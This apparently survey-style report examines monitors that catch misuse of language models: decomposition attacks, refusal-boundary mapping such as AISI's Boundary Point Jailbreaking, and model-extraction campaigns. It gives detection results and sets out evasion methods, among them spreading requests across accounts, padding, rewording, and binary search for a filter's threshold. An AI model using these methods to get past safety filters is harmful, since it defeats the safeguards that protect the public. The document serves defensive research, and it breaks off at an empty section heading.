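The simplest design checks the whole conversation again whenever the user adds something. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published monitors of this kind along with DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into smaller requests. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a special prompt. It receives a list of the user's requests so far, which is the only stored state, and returns the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. The service steps in when that probability passes a threshold. In one variant, the model lists up to five guesses about the user's goal, gives each a probability of harm, and uses the highest.

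*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reran these prompts on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. At a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations, the basic prompt caught 94.4% of the harmful ones. Asking the model to reason before answering raised this to 94.9%.

The design does much worse when the service can't identify which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) tested a version that read a fixed window of recent requests from a stream that mixed many users. This version flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, presumably because unrelated requests from different users can look like parts of a single plan.

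Rereading also takes much more computation as a conversation grows. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each message processes 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. But a small model can do the rereading. The benchmark's own rereading monitors still ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one at least 90% of the time when they ran on a model with 2 billion parameters.

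### Checking the reply before the user sees it

A list of requests doesn't show how much the model has given away. The pupil collecting an essay piece by piece from a tutoring model might ask for a sample paragraph on bread prices. The model could offer advice on structure or write the paragraph. The request is the same either way, but only the finished paragraph completes the essay.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore built a monitor called TurnGate that reads the conversation so far and the model's next reply before the user sees it. TurnGate either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. Its target is the earliest turn at which the conversation, including the new reply, would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful goal. If *t*\* is that turn and the monitor blocks at turn *b*, there are three possible outcomes for an attack:

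- *b* = *t*\*: the monitor blocks the completing reply and no earlier one
- *b* < *t*\*: the monitor withholds replies that were not yet enough to cause harm
- *b* > *t*\*: the attacker already has everything needed

A harmless conversation has no such turn, so any block there is a false positive. Training rewards TurnGate for blocking exactly at *t*\* and for leaving harmless conversations alone, and penalizes it for late or false blocks. The penalty for an early block depends on how early it is. In one version, a block at turn *b* brings a penalty proportional to 1 − *b*/*t*\*, so blocking at turn 6 when *t*\* is 8 brings a quarter of the maximum early penalty.

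To train this way, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known *t*\*. They had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity by questioning commercial models. After each reply, an evaluator that knew the goal judged whether the answers so far were enough to achieve it. They paired the harmful goals with 400 harmless ones that used similar technical vocabulary, so that TurnGate couldn't succeed by reacting to jargon. At 20 conversations per goal, they had 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, on which they trained a model with 4 billion parameters.

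Shen and colleagues found that TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors while keeping wrongful refusals low, and that these results held for other subjects, attackers and models. However, *t*\* is only as accurate as the evaluator that set it, and the evaluator was given the goal, which TurnGate does not have in use. TurnGate's memory also covers only one conversation, so it has no history when an attacker opens a new one.

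In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads replies, unlike one that reads only requests, forces the service to either hold back the text until the check is done or risk showing the user part of a reply before blocking it.

### Matching requests across all traffic

TwinGate uses only the text of each request, which it compares with earlier requests from all senders. It does not assume that the service knows which requests came from the same sender.

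The comparison relies on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Ordinary encoders group texts by topic, which doesn't help much when the pieces of an attack concern different topics. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder to place all the pieces of one harmful goal close together and to push harmless requests away from them. They also included the complete goal in each training group. Even if two pieces have nothing in common, each shares something with the goal, which draws them together. Leaving out the goal made the results much worse.

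For each new request, TwinGate first uses an ordinary encoder to check whether someone has already asked nearly the same thing. If so, it repeats its earlier decision. This keeps it from blocking a harmless question just because many people ask it. If the request is new, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request. It blocks the new request if the two are close enough, even if the earlier one did not look suspicious. The first piece of a new attack usually passes because nothing related is stored yet.

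Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals, and tested TwinGate on goals it had not seen in training. It blocked at least one piece for 77% of the harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, so the attacker had already received between one and two answers. When the researchers required three similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, TwinGate caught only 51% of the goals.

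Blocking one piece may not stop an attack, because the attacker can try another route. The TwinGate evaluation therefore included an automated attacker that adapted to refusals. It succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. The attacker's failed attempts stayed in the database and made its later ones easier to match. Rewording every request raised its success rate to 16%, and full knowledge of the encoder raised it to 18%.

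On a server with four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for monitors built on larger language models. One processor could store the records of about 6 million requests, which is just under an hour of traffic at full speed.

The false-positive rate is harder to interpret because the harmless requests came from general collections of chat, coding and writing tasks, and few of them are likely to be for the same things as the pieces of an attack. Sun and colleagues later tested TwinGate with harmless requests that were for the same things, and with accounts the service could not link. In that test, TwinGate stopped no attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate, as a later section explains.

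### Sending suspicious clusters to a judge

The monitor Brown and colleagues published in 2026 also works across accounts, but it uses similarity only to decide what to examine more closely. A stateless monitor gives each request, along with its conversation, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An encoder then assigns the request to a cluster of similar requests from any account, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

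A language model judge decides whether to refuse the request after reading it alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster. The judge is used only when the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or when the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold. For example, if the threshold for the top three scores is 1.5, three conversations that each score 0.55 would total 1.65 and go to the judge, although none of them would have attracted attention alone.

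To test the monitor, the researchers hid the pieces of 50 cybersecurity tasks in ordinary coding and web traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
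| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings, but not by a wide margin. Its false-positive rate, at least 1.47% in these tests, is high for a service that handles a million conversations a day. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because the judge rarely had to read anything.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that different file names and vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters, which delayed the judge. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues let the monitor draw on several related clusters at once and tightened the rules for what each cluster keeps.

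People who attempted ordinary jailbreaks tended to reuse variants of the same text under different accounts, and the monitor unexpectedly flagged them more often as these variants accumulated. More text within a single conversation improved detection only up to a point.

### A common benchmark

These results are hard to compare because each team used its own attacks, harmless traffic and definition of a successful detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* scores different monitors on the same set of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks, and others contain prompt injections, in which a harmful instruction arrives inside something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless counterparts and versions in which the agent refuses.

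Each monitor uses a threshold at which it flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts, and its catch rate is the share of harmful transcripts it flags at that threshold. A second score counts only timely flags, which fall between the agent's first commitment to a harmful action and the action that completes the goal. In one example, the agent first commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends off stolen financial data at message 68, so flags at messages 1 and 71 don't count toward the second score.

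The table gives results for five of the 17 monitor configurations, all with Google's open Gemma 4 model as the judge.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up tasks caught | Caught in time | Injections caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| All requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% | over limit | over limit |
| All requests together, Chen's basic prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% | over limit | over limit |
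| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

"Over limit" means no threshold kept false positives at or below 10%. Monitors that judged the requests did slightly better on decomposition attacks but failed on injections, partly because the harmless injection transcripts contain the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones and differ only in how the agent responds to it. Monitors that judged the agent's actions worked on both, so the last two in the table are the best overall.

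None of the monitors timed its flags well on decomposition attacks, and almost all the badly timed flags were early. Some early flags would still be useful, because the monitor that judged all requests often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful action, in time to stop it. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that honest users also take, such as looking up a company's website.

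With most of the judging models, the action-based monitors also wrongly flagged as harmful between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step.

The catch rates are high partly because the attacks were easy to detect. A monitor that saw only one message at a time caught 78% of the split-up tasks, so many of the pieces must have looked suspicious on their own. By contrast, Brown and colleagues' distributed attack got past a standard monitor four times out of five. The benchmark also puts each attack in a single transcript, so it can't test monitors that search across accounts. One model wrote nearly all the agents' messages and tool results. The timing scores would also fall by about 12 percentage points on average if the threshold were set on separate data.

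### The effect of harmless requests in the history

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that Chen and colleagues found that placing random harmless sub-tasks between the pieces of an attack can make it harder to recognise.

Brown and colleagues measured a similar effect across accounts. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 3% or less. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, catching 85% required a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The monitor's advantage over the stateless monitor also narrowed as the harmless traffic grew.

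TwinGate was less sensitive to harmless text because it looks only for the single closest match. When Sun and colleagues put harmless text into the same request as a piece of an attack, the attacker succeeded between 2% and 10% of the time, depending on the arrangement, compared with 9% without it. Harmless traffic matters to TwinGate mainly when it fills the memory. The researchers spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible and limited how many records TwinGate could keep, merging similar ones to save room. Detection held up when the memory had room for 25% of all requests, weakened noticeably at 15% and deteriorated badly at 10%.

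### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest users. The share of flags that are right is:

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The false-positive rate affects this share far more than the catch rate does. Catching all 100 attackers would raise the share to only 9%. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and varies the false-positive rate.

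| False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |

The last row uses the unified benchmark's false-positive limit. On the benchmark's main set of split-up tasks, where half the transcripts are harmful, about nine in ten flags at that limit are correct. That share depends on how common attacks are in the test, so the benchmark reports catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

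Wrongful blocks also accumulate as a user sends more requests. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, about 18% of honest users will have at least one of their first 100 requests blocked. That rate may be tolerable if the monitor only refuses a single answer, but not if it suspends the account.

If the service in the example suspended every flagged account automatically, it would shut out 11 honest users for each attacker. A flag makes more sense as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a slower check examines the 1,090 flagged accounts, still flags 90% of the attackers and clears 95% of the honest users. That leaves 81 attackers and 50 honest users, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. At ten minutes a case, human reviewers would need about 22 hours for the remaining 131 accounts, instead of 182 for the original list. The slower check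 can also read much more per account, because it covers only about one account in 900.

This calculation is optimistic if both checks make the same mistakes. If a cheap monitor wrongly flags a security engineer's work as an attack, a better one may too, so the second check should use different evidence, such as what the customer's business does.

Review also takes time, so an attack may finish first. To prevent this, the judge in Brown and colleagues' monitor decides before the model answers. *SoK* suggests that a monitor can update its assessment as linked turns arrive and start a review once the evidence crosses a threshold, without waiting for the conversation to end.

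### What the database auditor had that these monitors lack

Like the auditors, these monitors judge what a new answer would add to earlier ones. But an auditor of sum queries can prove by row reduction whether the answers reveal someone's salary, so two correct auditors with the same log will always agree.

For text, a model must judge both what a request means and whether the answers so far amount to compromise, and it can get either wrong. Brown and colleagues' testers exploited the first judgement by changing the vocabulary of a task so that its requests landed in different clusters. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues tested the second by asking a language model whether small sets of requests were each enough to complete a prohibited task. They could catch every sufficient set only by accepting a false-positive rate of 48.3%.

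An auditor's guarantee also covers every possible series of questions, whereas a monitor's catch rate is measured only on attacks someone has tried. The unified benchmark paper therefore warns that a good score does not show how well a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary.

Most of these monitors also aren't simulatable. A monitor that reads only one user's requests comes close, because the user could in principle predict its decisions by running the same model on those requests. TwinGate's decisions depend on other people's requests, which the user can't see. TurnGate's decisions depend on the reply it withholds, so a refusal after several ordinary answers suggests that this reply contained the missing piece. To avoid that leak, TurnGate would have to decide without reading the reply, but then it couldn't distinguish advice on structure from the finished paragraph.

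## Detecting someone who maps where a model refuses

Someone who maps a refusal boundary needs to know only whether each request was refused, not what the model answered. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score from 1 to 1,024 and denies any request at or above a secret threshold. If a user sends a request that scores 512, a denial means the threshold is 512 or lower, and an answer means it is higher. Either result rules out half the possible thresholds. Each further request that scores in the middle of the remaining range halves it again. After ten decisions only one possible threshold remains, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power.

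No monitor could pick out ten such requests from ordinary traffic. But mapping a real filter takes far more, because requests vary in many ways, such as topic, level of detail, wording and stated purpose. If the threshold depends on five other features of a request, each with ten settings, there are 100,000 combinations, and mapping them all at ten requests each would take a million requests. An attacker may need to find only one gap in the filter, but can't see the filter's scores and so doesn't know which change to a request will bring it closer to that gap.

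Randomness in a filter's decisions increases the number needed to find its threshold. If the filter makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, each decision carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, and the search takes at least 19 decisions on average. A decision that the user could easily predict also carries little information. If a filter denies 99 out of 100 variants of a request, each decision carries 0.08 bits on average. An efficient search therefore consists mostly of requests close to the boundary, where some variants pass and others don't.

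In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated search that uses only a filter's decisions to block or pass each request. AISI reported that the search defeated Anthropic's filters after about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 after about 800,000. The queries cost about $330 and $210 respectively, so the price would not stop a determined attacker. The defender has a better chance of catching the attack by the number of related requests, because few ordinary users send so many.

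### Why every decision gives something away

A simulatable auditor decides whether to deny a query without looking at the secret data, so its denials reveal nothing about that data. In boundary mapping, the secret is the rule for denying queries. A filter must use this rule to decide, so its decisions gradually reveal it.

Users of a simulatable filter would have to be able to predict its every decision from what they already knew. The provider could achieve this by publishing the filter, but attackers could then search for gaps on their own computers, where no monitor would see them. Alternatively, the provider could have the filter deny every request on a certain subject. These denials would reveal nothing, but the filter would still have to decide which requests belong to the subject, and users could map that boundary.

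Publishing the policy behind the filter is much less risky, because the policy describes only what the provider means to refuse. An attacker wants to know where the filter departs from the policy, and the provider doesn't know most of those mistakes either.

Some services indicate why they blocked a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracks refusals over time, includes an error message from GPT-5 that attributes the block to safety reasons and links to a post about biology. Anyone who receives this message learns roughly which safeguard the request triggered. A bare error would reveal less, but an honest user would not know what to change.

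Every decision to answer or refuse reveals something about where the model refuses, so the provider can only limit how many decisions a user gets, make them less useful, delay the consequences, or detect the probing. All of these affect honest users too.

### Fewer and less useful decisions

Suppose a service suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten denials. A search that takes 660,000 requests, half of them denied, would take one account about 90 years. But a developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day through a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would average ten denials a day without the limit, and would be suspended on more than half of all days.

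The limit also does little if accounts are easy to replace, since 1,000 accounts could finish the same search in 33 days. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that providers make disposable identities harder to get, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. Those checks would exclude some honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

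Random decisions can slow a search substantially, but only if the filter is often wrong. In the opening example, the filter would have to be wrong 40% of the time to raise the minimum number of decisions from ten to about 344. The provider could restrict the random decisions to requests near the threshold, so that clearly harmless requests always pass. The search would then quickly find the random zone but take much longer to find the exact threshold inside it. An attacker may not care about the exact threshold, however, and honest users whose work falls in that zone would get arbitrary refusals. Random decisions also mean that a refused request may pass if someone tries it again, as a later section explains.

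Another option is to move the refusal boundary further from the most harmful requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its filters block as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for other models. Someone who finds the edge of the margin is still some distance from requests that could cause serious harm. Anthropic acknowledges that a larger margin means more false positives. A larger margin also doesn't help when the filter mistakenly gives a disguised request a low score.

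A provider can also mislead attackers by replacing refusals with decoys, which look like harmful answers but contain nothing useful. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*. An automated attacker treats the decoy as a success and stops searching. Averaged over four attack methods and four collections of harmful requests, the decoys lowered the attackers' success rate by 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model.

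Zhao and colleagues found no loss of quality on a standard test of how well models follow instructions. But the system sends decoys only when the model refuses, so the test is weak evidence of how decoys affect people whose harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. A pharmacist who asks about a dangerous drug interaction might get a convincing but meaningless reply, whereas after a plain refusal they would at least have checked a reference book.

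### Detecting near-duplicate images

Researchers first learned to detect this kind of search on image classifiers, which attackers fool by altering a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. This usually takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced a monitor that looks for these near-duplicates in each account's history.

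The monitor stores each image as an encoding of 256 numbers, much as TwinGate does with text. For each new image, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag only 0.1% of the images in a standard collection of small photographs sent in random order.

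They then ran two standard attacks. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a monitor that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. If the service closed the account after each detection, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. When the researchers disguised the queries, their most effective attack still set off 97 detections.

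An attacker using a single account could avoid detection by waiting for the service to delete old records. But if the service kept each record for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing the encodings would cost at most 14 cents per user per month.

However, this monitor cannot connect similar images from different accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that compares each image with recent queries from all accounts. The system computes a fingerprint from many small parts of the image, so a slight alteration leaves most of the fingerprint unchanged. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, although one type took almost 40.

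Blacklight also flagged more than 90% of the queries in most attacks, while the earlier monitor flagged fewer than 2%. The earlier monitor clears its record after each detection, so its rate is about what one detection in every 51 queries would produce. The difference matters when an attacker has many accounts and continues after every ban. When the service rejected each flagged query, such attackers never succeeded against Blacklight but succeeded 78–100% of the time against the earlier monitor.

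Attackers later evaded detectors of this kind by adapting their methods. Harmless near-duplicates can also cause false positives. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on traffic in which more than a quarter of the harmless images were camera stills, many with almost the same background. With its default settings, it wrongly flagged an average of 31% of harmless images in one set of tests and 42% in another. Retuning removed these false positives, but Blacklight then caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

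Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derived upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of such monitors. To do better than similarity alone allows, a monitor must use other evidence.

Lee and colleagues used the order of the queries to detect attacks. An attacker chooses each image in response to the last result, so the classifier's confidence tends to shift in a pattern from one query to the next. A camera's next picture doesn't depend on the last result. Once their monitor has collected at least 15 similar images, it tests for such a pattern in the classifier's confidence. It caught all the attack queries, to the nearest per cent, and wrongly flagged 0% and 6% of harmless images in the two sets of tests.

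### Delaying the consequences

A ban also tells the attacker that the monitor detected a search. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who records exactly when the service closes an account can learn roughly 5.6 bits of information about the similarity test, using about 68 queries.

To reduce this leak, the service could close a flagged account only when its total number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no account sends more than about a million queries, there are just 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits. But the delay can let an attacker send up to twice as many queries from each account, and so need only half as many accounts. Longer delays have the same drawback and also make mistakes harder to correct, because an honest customer who loses an account hours after the request that triggered the ban can't tell which request it was.

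The provider could go further and delay the decisions themselves. If users received them once a day, the search in the opening example would take ten days. A user could finish in two days by sending requests at 31 evenly spaced levels on the first day, which would narrow the 1,024 levels to a group of 32, and 31 more requests on the second day to find the right level within that group. This would take 62 requests instead of ten, so a monitor would have more to detect. Chatbot users wouldn't wait a day for a reply, though, so this could work only for customers who submit large jobs in bulk.

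### Looking for the same pattern in text

Blacklight leaves text to future work. Text is harder in at least one respect, because harmless near-duplicates are common. For example, a company that uses one long instruction to sort thousands of customer emails sends almost identical requests. A detector therefore has to combine similarity with another signal, such as the filter's decisions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend looking for near-duplicates of requests that the service has already denied, and for accounts that repeatedly come close to their usage limits without exceeding them, which may indicate a slow search. The email company would rarely match the first pattern, since the filter passes nearly all its requests. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well these methods work.

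Another signal is an unusual number of borderline requests. Lee and colleagues describe a detector for image classifiers that flags accounts with many queries for which the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to its top two labels. For text, a filter that estimates the probability of harm could flag accounts with many requests close to its threshold. If 2% of ordinary requests fall that close, an account that has sent 500 requests should have about ten borderline ones, and 200 would stand out. But a toxicologist whose everyday questions are all borderline would stand out too. The signal may also come late, because an attacker who can reliably produce borderline queries is probably close to success.

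AISI drew a similar lesson from its own search. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because it doubts that better filters for single interactions would be enough. The two companies had exempted the test accounts from bans, so the test measured only the filters. AISI expects that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack.

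Providers act against whole accounts. For GPT-5, OpenAI can block a user of another company's application for suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and the whole company can lose access after repeated violations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers all kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how many of those users were mapping refusals, or how many others did so undetected.

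Nobody has published both a catch rate and a false-positive rate for boundary mapping on a deployed language model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that the main AI companies' in-house monitoring systems had no public evaluations. The closest evidence comes from the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026, which flagged jailbreak attempts more often as people reused variants of the same text. This suggests that near-duplicate detection can work for text, but those people were trying to get answers, and a careful mapper might send far less conspicuous requests.

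### Honest users with the same pattern

Most people who reword a denied request are probably not attackers. A crime novelist who asks about poisons and is refused will explain that the question is for a book, then leave out a detail, then ask more generally. Each attempt is a near-duplicate of a denied request. The test that Lee and colleagues use to clear cameras wouldn't clear the novelist, who, like an attacker, chooses each request in response to the last decision.

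Such users could easily outnumber attackers. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests a day and wrongly denies 0.5% of them. If one wrongful denial in ten leads the user to try at least three rewordings, 5,000 harmless series of requests match the pattern each day. A monitor that flagged every match would mostly flag people whose harmless requests had been wrongly denied.

The length of the series is more useful. The novelist will get an answer or give up after a few attempts, whereas a search from one account may run to thousands. But an attacker who divided 660,000 requests among 66,000 accounts would send only ten from each. The monitor would then have to match requests across accounts, as Blacklight does for images. It could then mistake a faulty filter for an attack, because if an update wrongly blocked a popular question, thousands of people would reword it on the same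 day.

The length of a search doesn't distinguish attackers from red-teamers, who probe a system so that its weaknesses can be fixed. AISI's search was as long as any attacker's would have been. Academics who map refusals produce the same pattern on a smaller scale, such as the 900 graded requests in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*. A provider therefore needs evidence besides the requests to recognise these users.

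One way to avoid banning researchers is to approve them in advance. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity work through its Trusted Access programme, and AISI's exemption from bans served the same purpose. Researchers without such an arrangement risk losing their accounts, and OpenAI says in its GPT-5 guidance that it currently cannot reverse a block on an individual user. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A provider that bans researchers may therefore never hear about a gap that an attacker with more accounts later finds.

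## Detecting campaigns that measure or copy a model's abilities

The monitors for boundary mapping look for reworded requests and repeated denials. Distillation campaigns and capability mapping produce few of these, because they rely on many different questions that the model will answer. A monitor has to detect them from what their questions have in common, but ordinary users' questions often share a lot too.

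### Monitors that examine one account

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early monitor to detect attempts to copy image classifiers. For each image an account sends, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones in fixed steps produces a spike in the distances instead. Once an account has sent about 100 images, PRADA scores from 0 to 1 how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

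On a classifier of handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 images, soon after the attackers switched from real images to altered ones. It needed 5,560 images to catch a slower attack. No simulated honest user set off an alarm. Detection was harder on a classifier of road signs, because a car approaching a sign sends a series of nearly identical pictures, and the distances between them, like those between attack images, don't fit a bell curve. A threshold low enough to tolerate such pictures missed one of four attacks, and raising it enough to catch that attack caused many false alarms on the pictures.

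Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold could hide by sending extra images, three to ten times as many as the attack needed. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that PRADA also misses copying methods that use natural images from another collection, such as pictures of clothing sent to a digit classifier, because the distances between those images look ordinary.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, uses an encoder trained to recognise similar queries and looks for accounts that send too many similar pairs. According to Khilar, attackers who adapt to SEAT need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

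That is a significant burden for the attacker only if accounts are hard to get. Both monitors examine each account separately, so spreading the queries over enough accounts defeats them, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge for PRADA. If 10,000 queries come from 200 accounts, each account sends 50, but PRADA needs 100 from an account before it runs its first test.

Detectors can look for a campaign split across accounts by comparing the accounts with one another. *FDINet* (2023) measures how much each account's queries differ from the model's training data and treats accounts that differ in similar ways as possible partners. But Khilar calculates that when an attacker divides a campaign at random among *K* accounts, each pair shows only about 1/*K* of the campaign's signal. With 50 accounts there are 1,225 pairs, and there may be no single pair that looks suspicious, although adding them all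 together recovers the full signal.

### Testing all the traffic together

Another option is to ignore accounts and check whether the whole stream of queries has changed. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) does this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It adds the average similarity between queries within the new traffic to the average within a sample of past harmless traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets have the same mix of queries, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero.

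The researchers compared MMD with adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT on windows of 1,500 queries. The last four columns show how often each monitor flagged a window when the given share of its queries came from an attacker.

| Monitor | Harmless windows flagged | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
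| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD did much better than the older methods, but the harmless queries in each experiment usually came from a single collection, such as film reviews, which is far more uniform than real traffic. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on real chats, it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, though its threshold was meant to allow only 1%. It caught 60% of campaigns that used a collection of mathematics questions.

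The result also depends on how the attacker gets the questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, present a benchmark that covers an attack from the first query to the finished copy. They tested the three monitors against two copying methods, using 1,000 queries per method in batches of 50.

| Source of the attacker's questions | MMD | SEAT | PRADA |
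|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool, 80% of it real users' prompts | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Templates and follow-up questions | 100% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of questions built from templates and almost none of the batches drawn from the pool. PRADA caught one batch in total and wrongly flagged one of the four harmless batches. MMD and SEAT flagged no harmless batches, but four are too few to show that a monitor is reliable, because one that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless batches would still have about a 32% chance of flagging none of the four.

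It isn't clear that using the pool made the copies worse. Over six standard tests, copies in the Llama family averaged 61.1% when trained on the pool and 59.1% when trained on the template questions. Copies in the Qwen family averaged 57.6% with the pool and 63.3% with the templates.

### Looking for accounts that vary together

Khilar, an independent researcher, combined the two approaches in a monitor that searches a whole week's traffic for groups of accounts with something unusual in common. It uses only the queries because it is designed for cases where linkage has failed.

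The data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Khilar designed the monitor on about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and tested it once on data from 17 later weeks. WildChat doesn't identify accounts, so Khilar counted each hashed IP address as one account. This merges people who share an address and splits one person's messages across accounts if they use several addresses. Consumer chats may also differ from the business traffic that a provider would most want to monitor.

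Each week, the monitor works in four steps:

1. The monitor uses an encoder to summarise each account's queries as a topic fingerprint.
2. The monitor subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would produce.
3. It searches for the strongest pattern in how the accounts differ from ordinary traffic and selects the accounts that contribute most to it.
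4. It scores this group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost all the scores from past weeks.

In the third step, the first version of the monitor gave more weight to accounts that differed more from ordinary traffic. This made it vulnerable to padding, in which the attacker mixes ordinary questions into every account. For example, an attacker's account might have a fingerprint that differs from normal by 6 units towards mathematics and 1 towards chemistry. If the attacker replaces half the account's queries with ordinary ones, the differences shrink to 3 and 0.5. A student who only asks about chemistry homework might differ by 10 units towards chemistry and would dominate the search.

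Khilar's improved version, called hollowed selection, compares only the directions of these differences. The padded account's difference is still six times as large in mathematics as in chemistry, so it matches the attacker's other accounts. The student's account differs in another direction and matches few others.

For the fourth step, Khilar found that a fixed threshold soon went out of date. One meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 12% of later weeks. Shuffling individual accounts between weeks to simulate harmless traffic also failed, because it broke up groups of ordinary users with similar questions. The monitor therefore has to set its threshold from whole past weeks, comparing each with the traffic before it.

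### Standing out from ordinary groups

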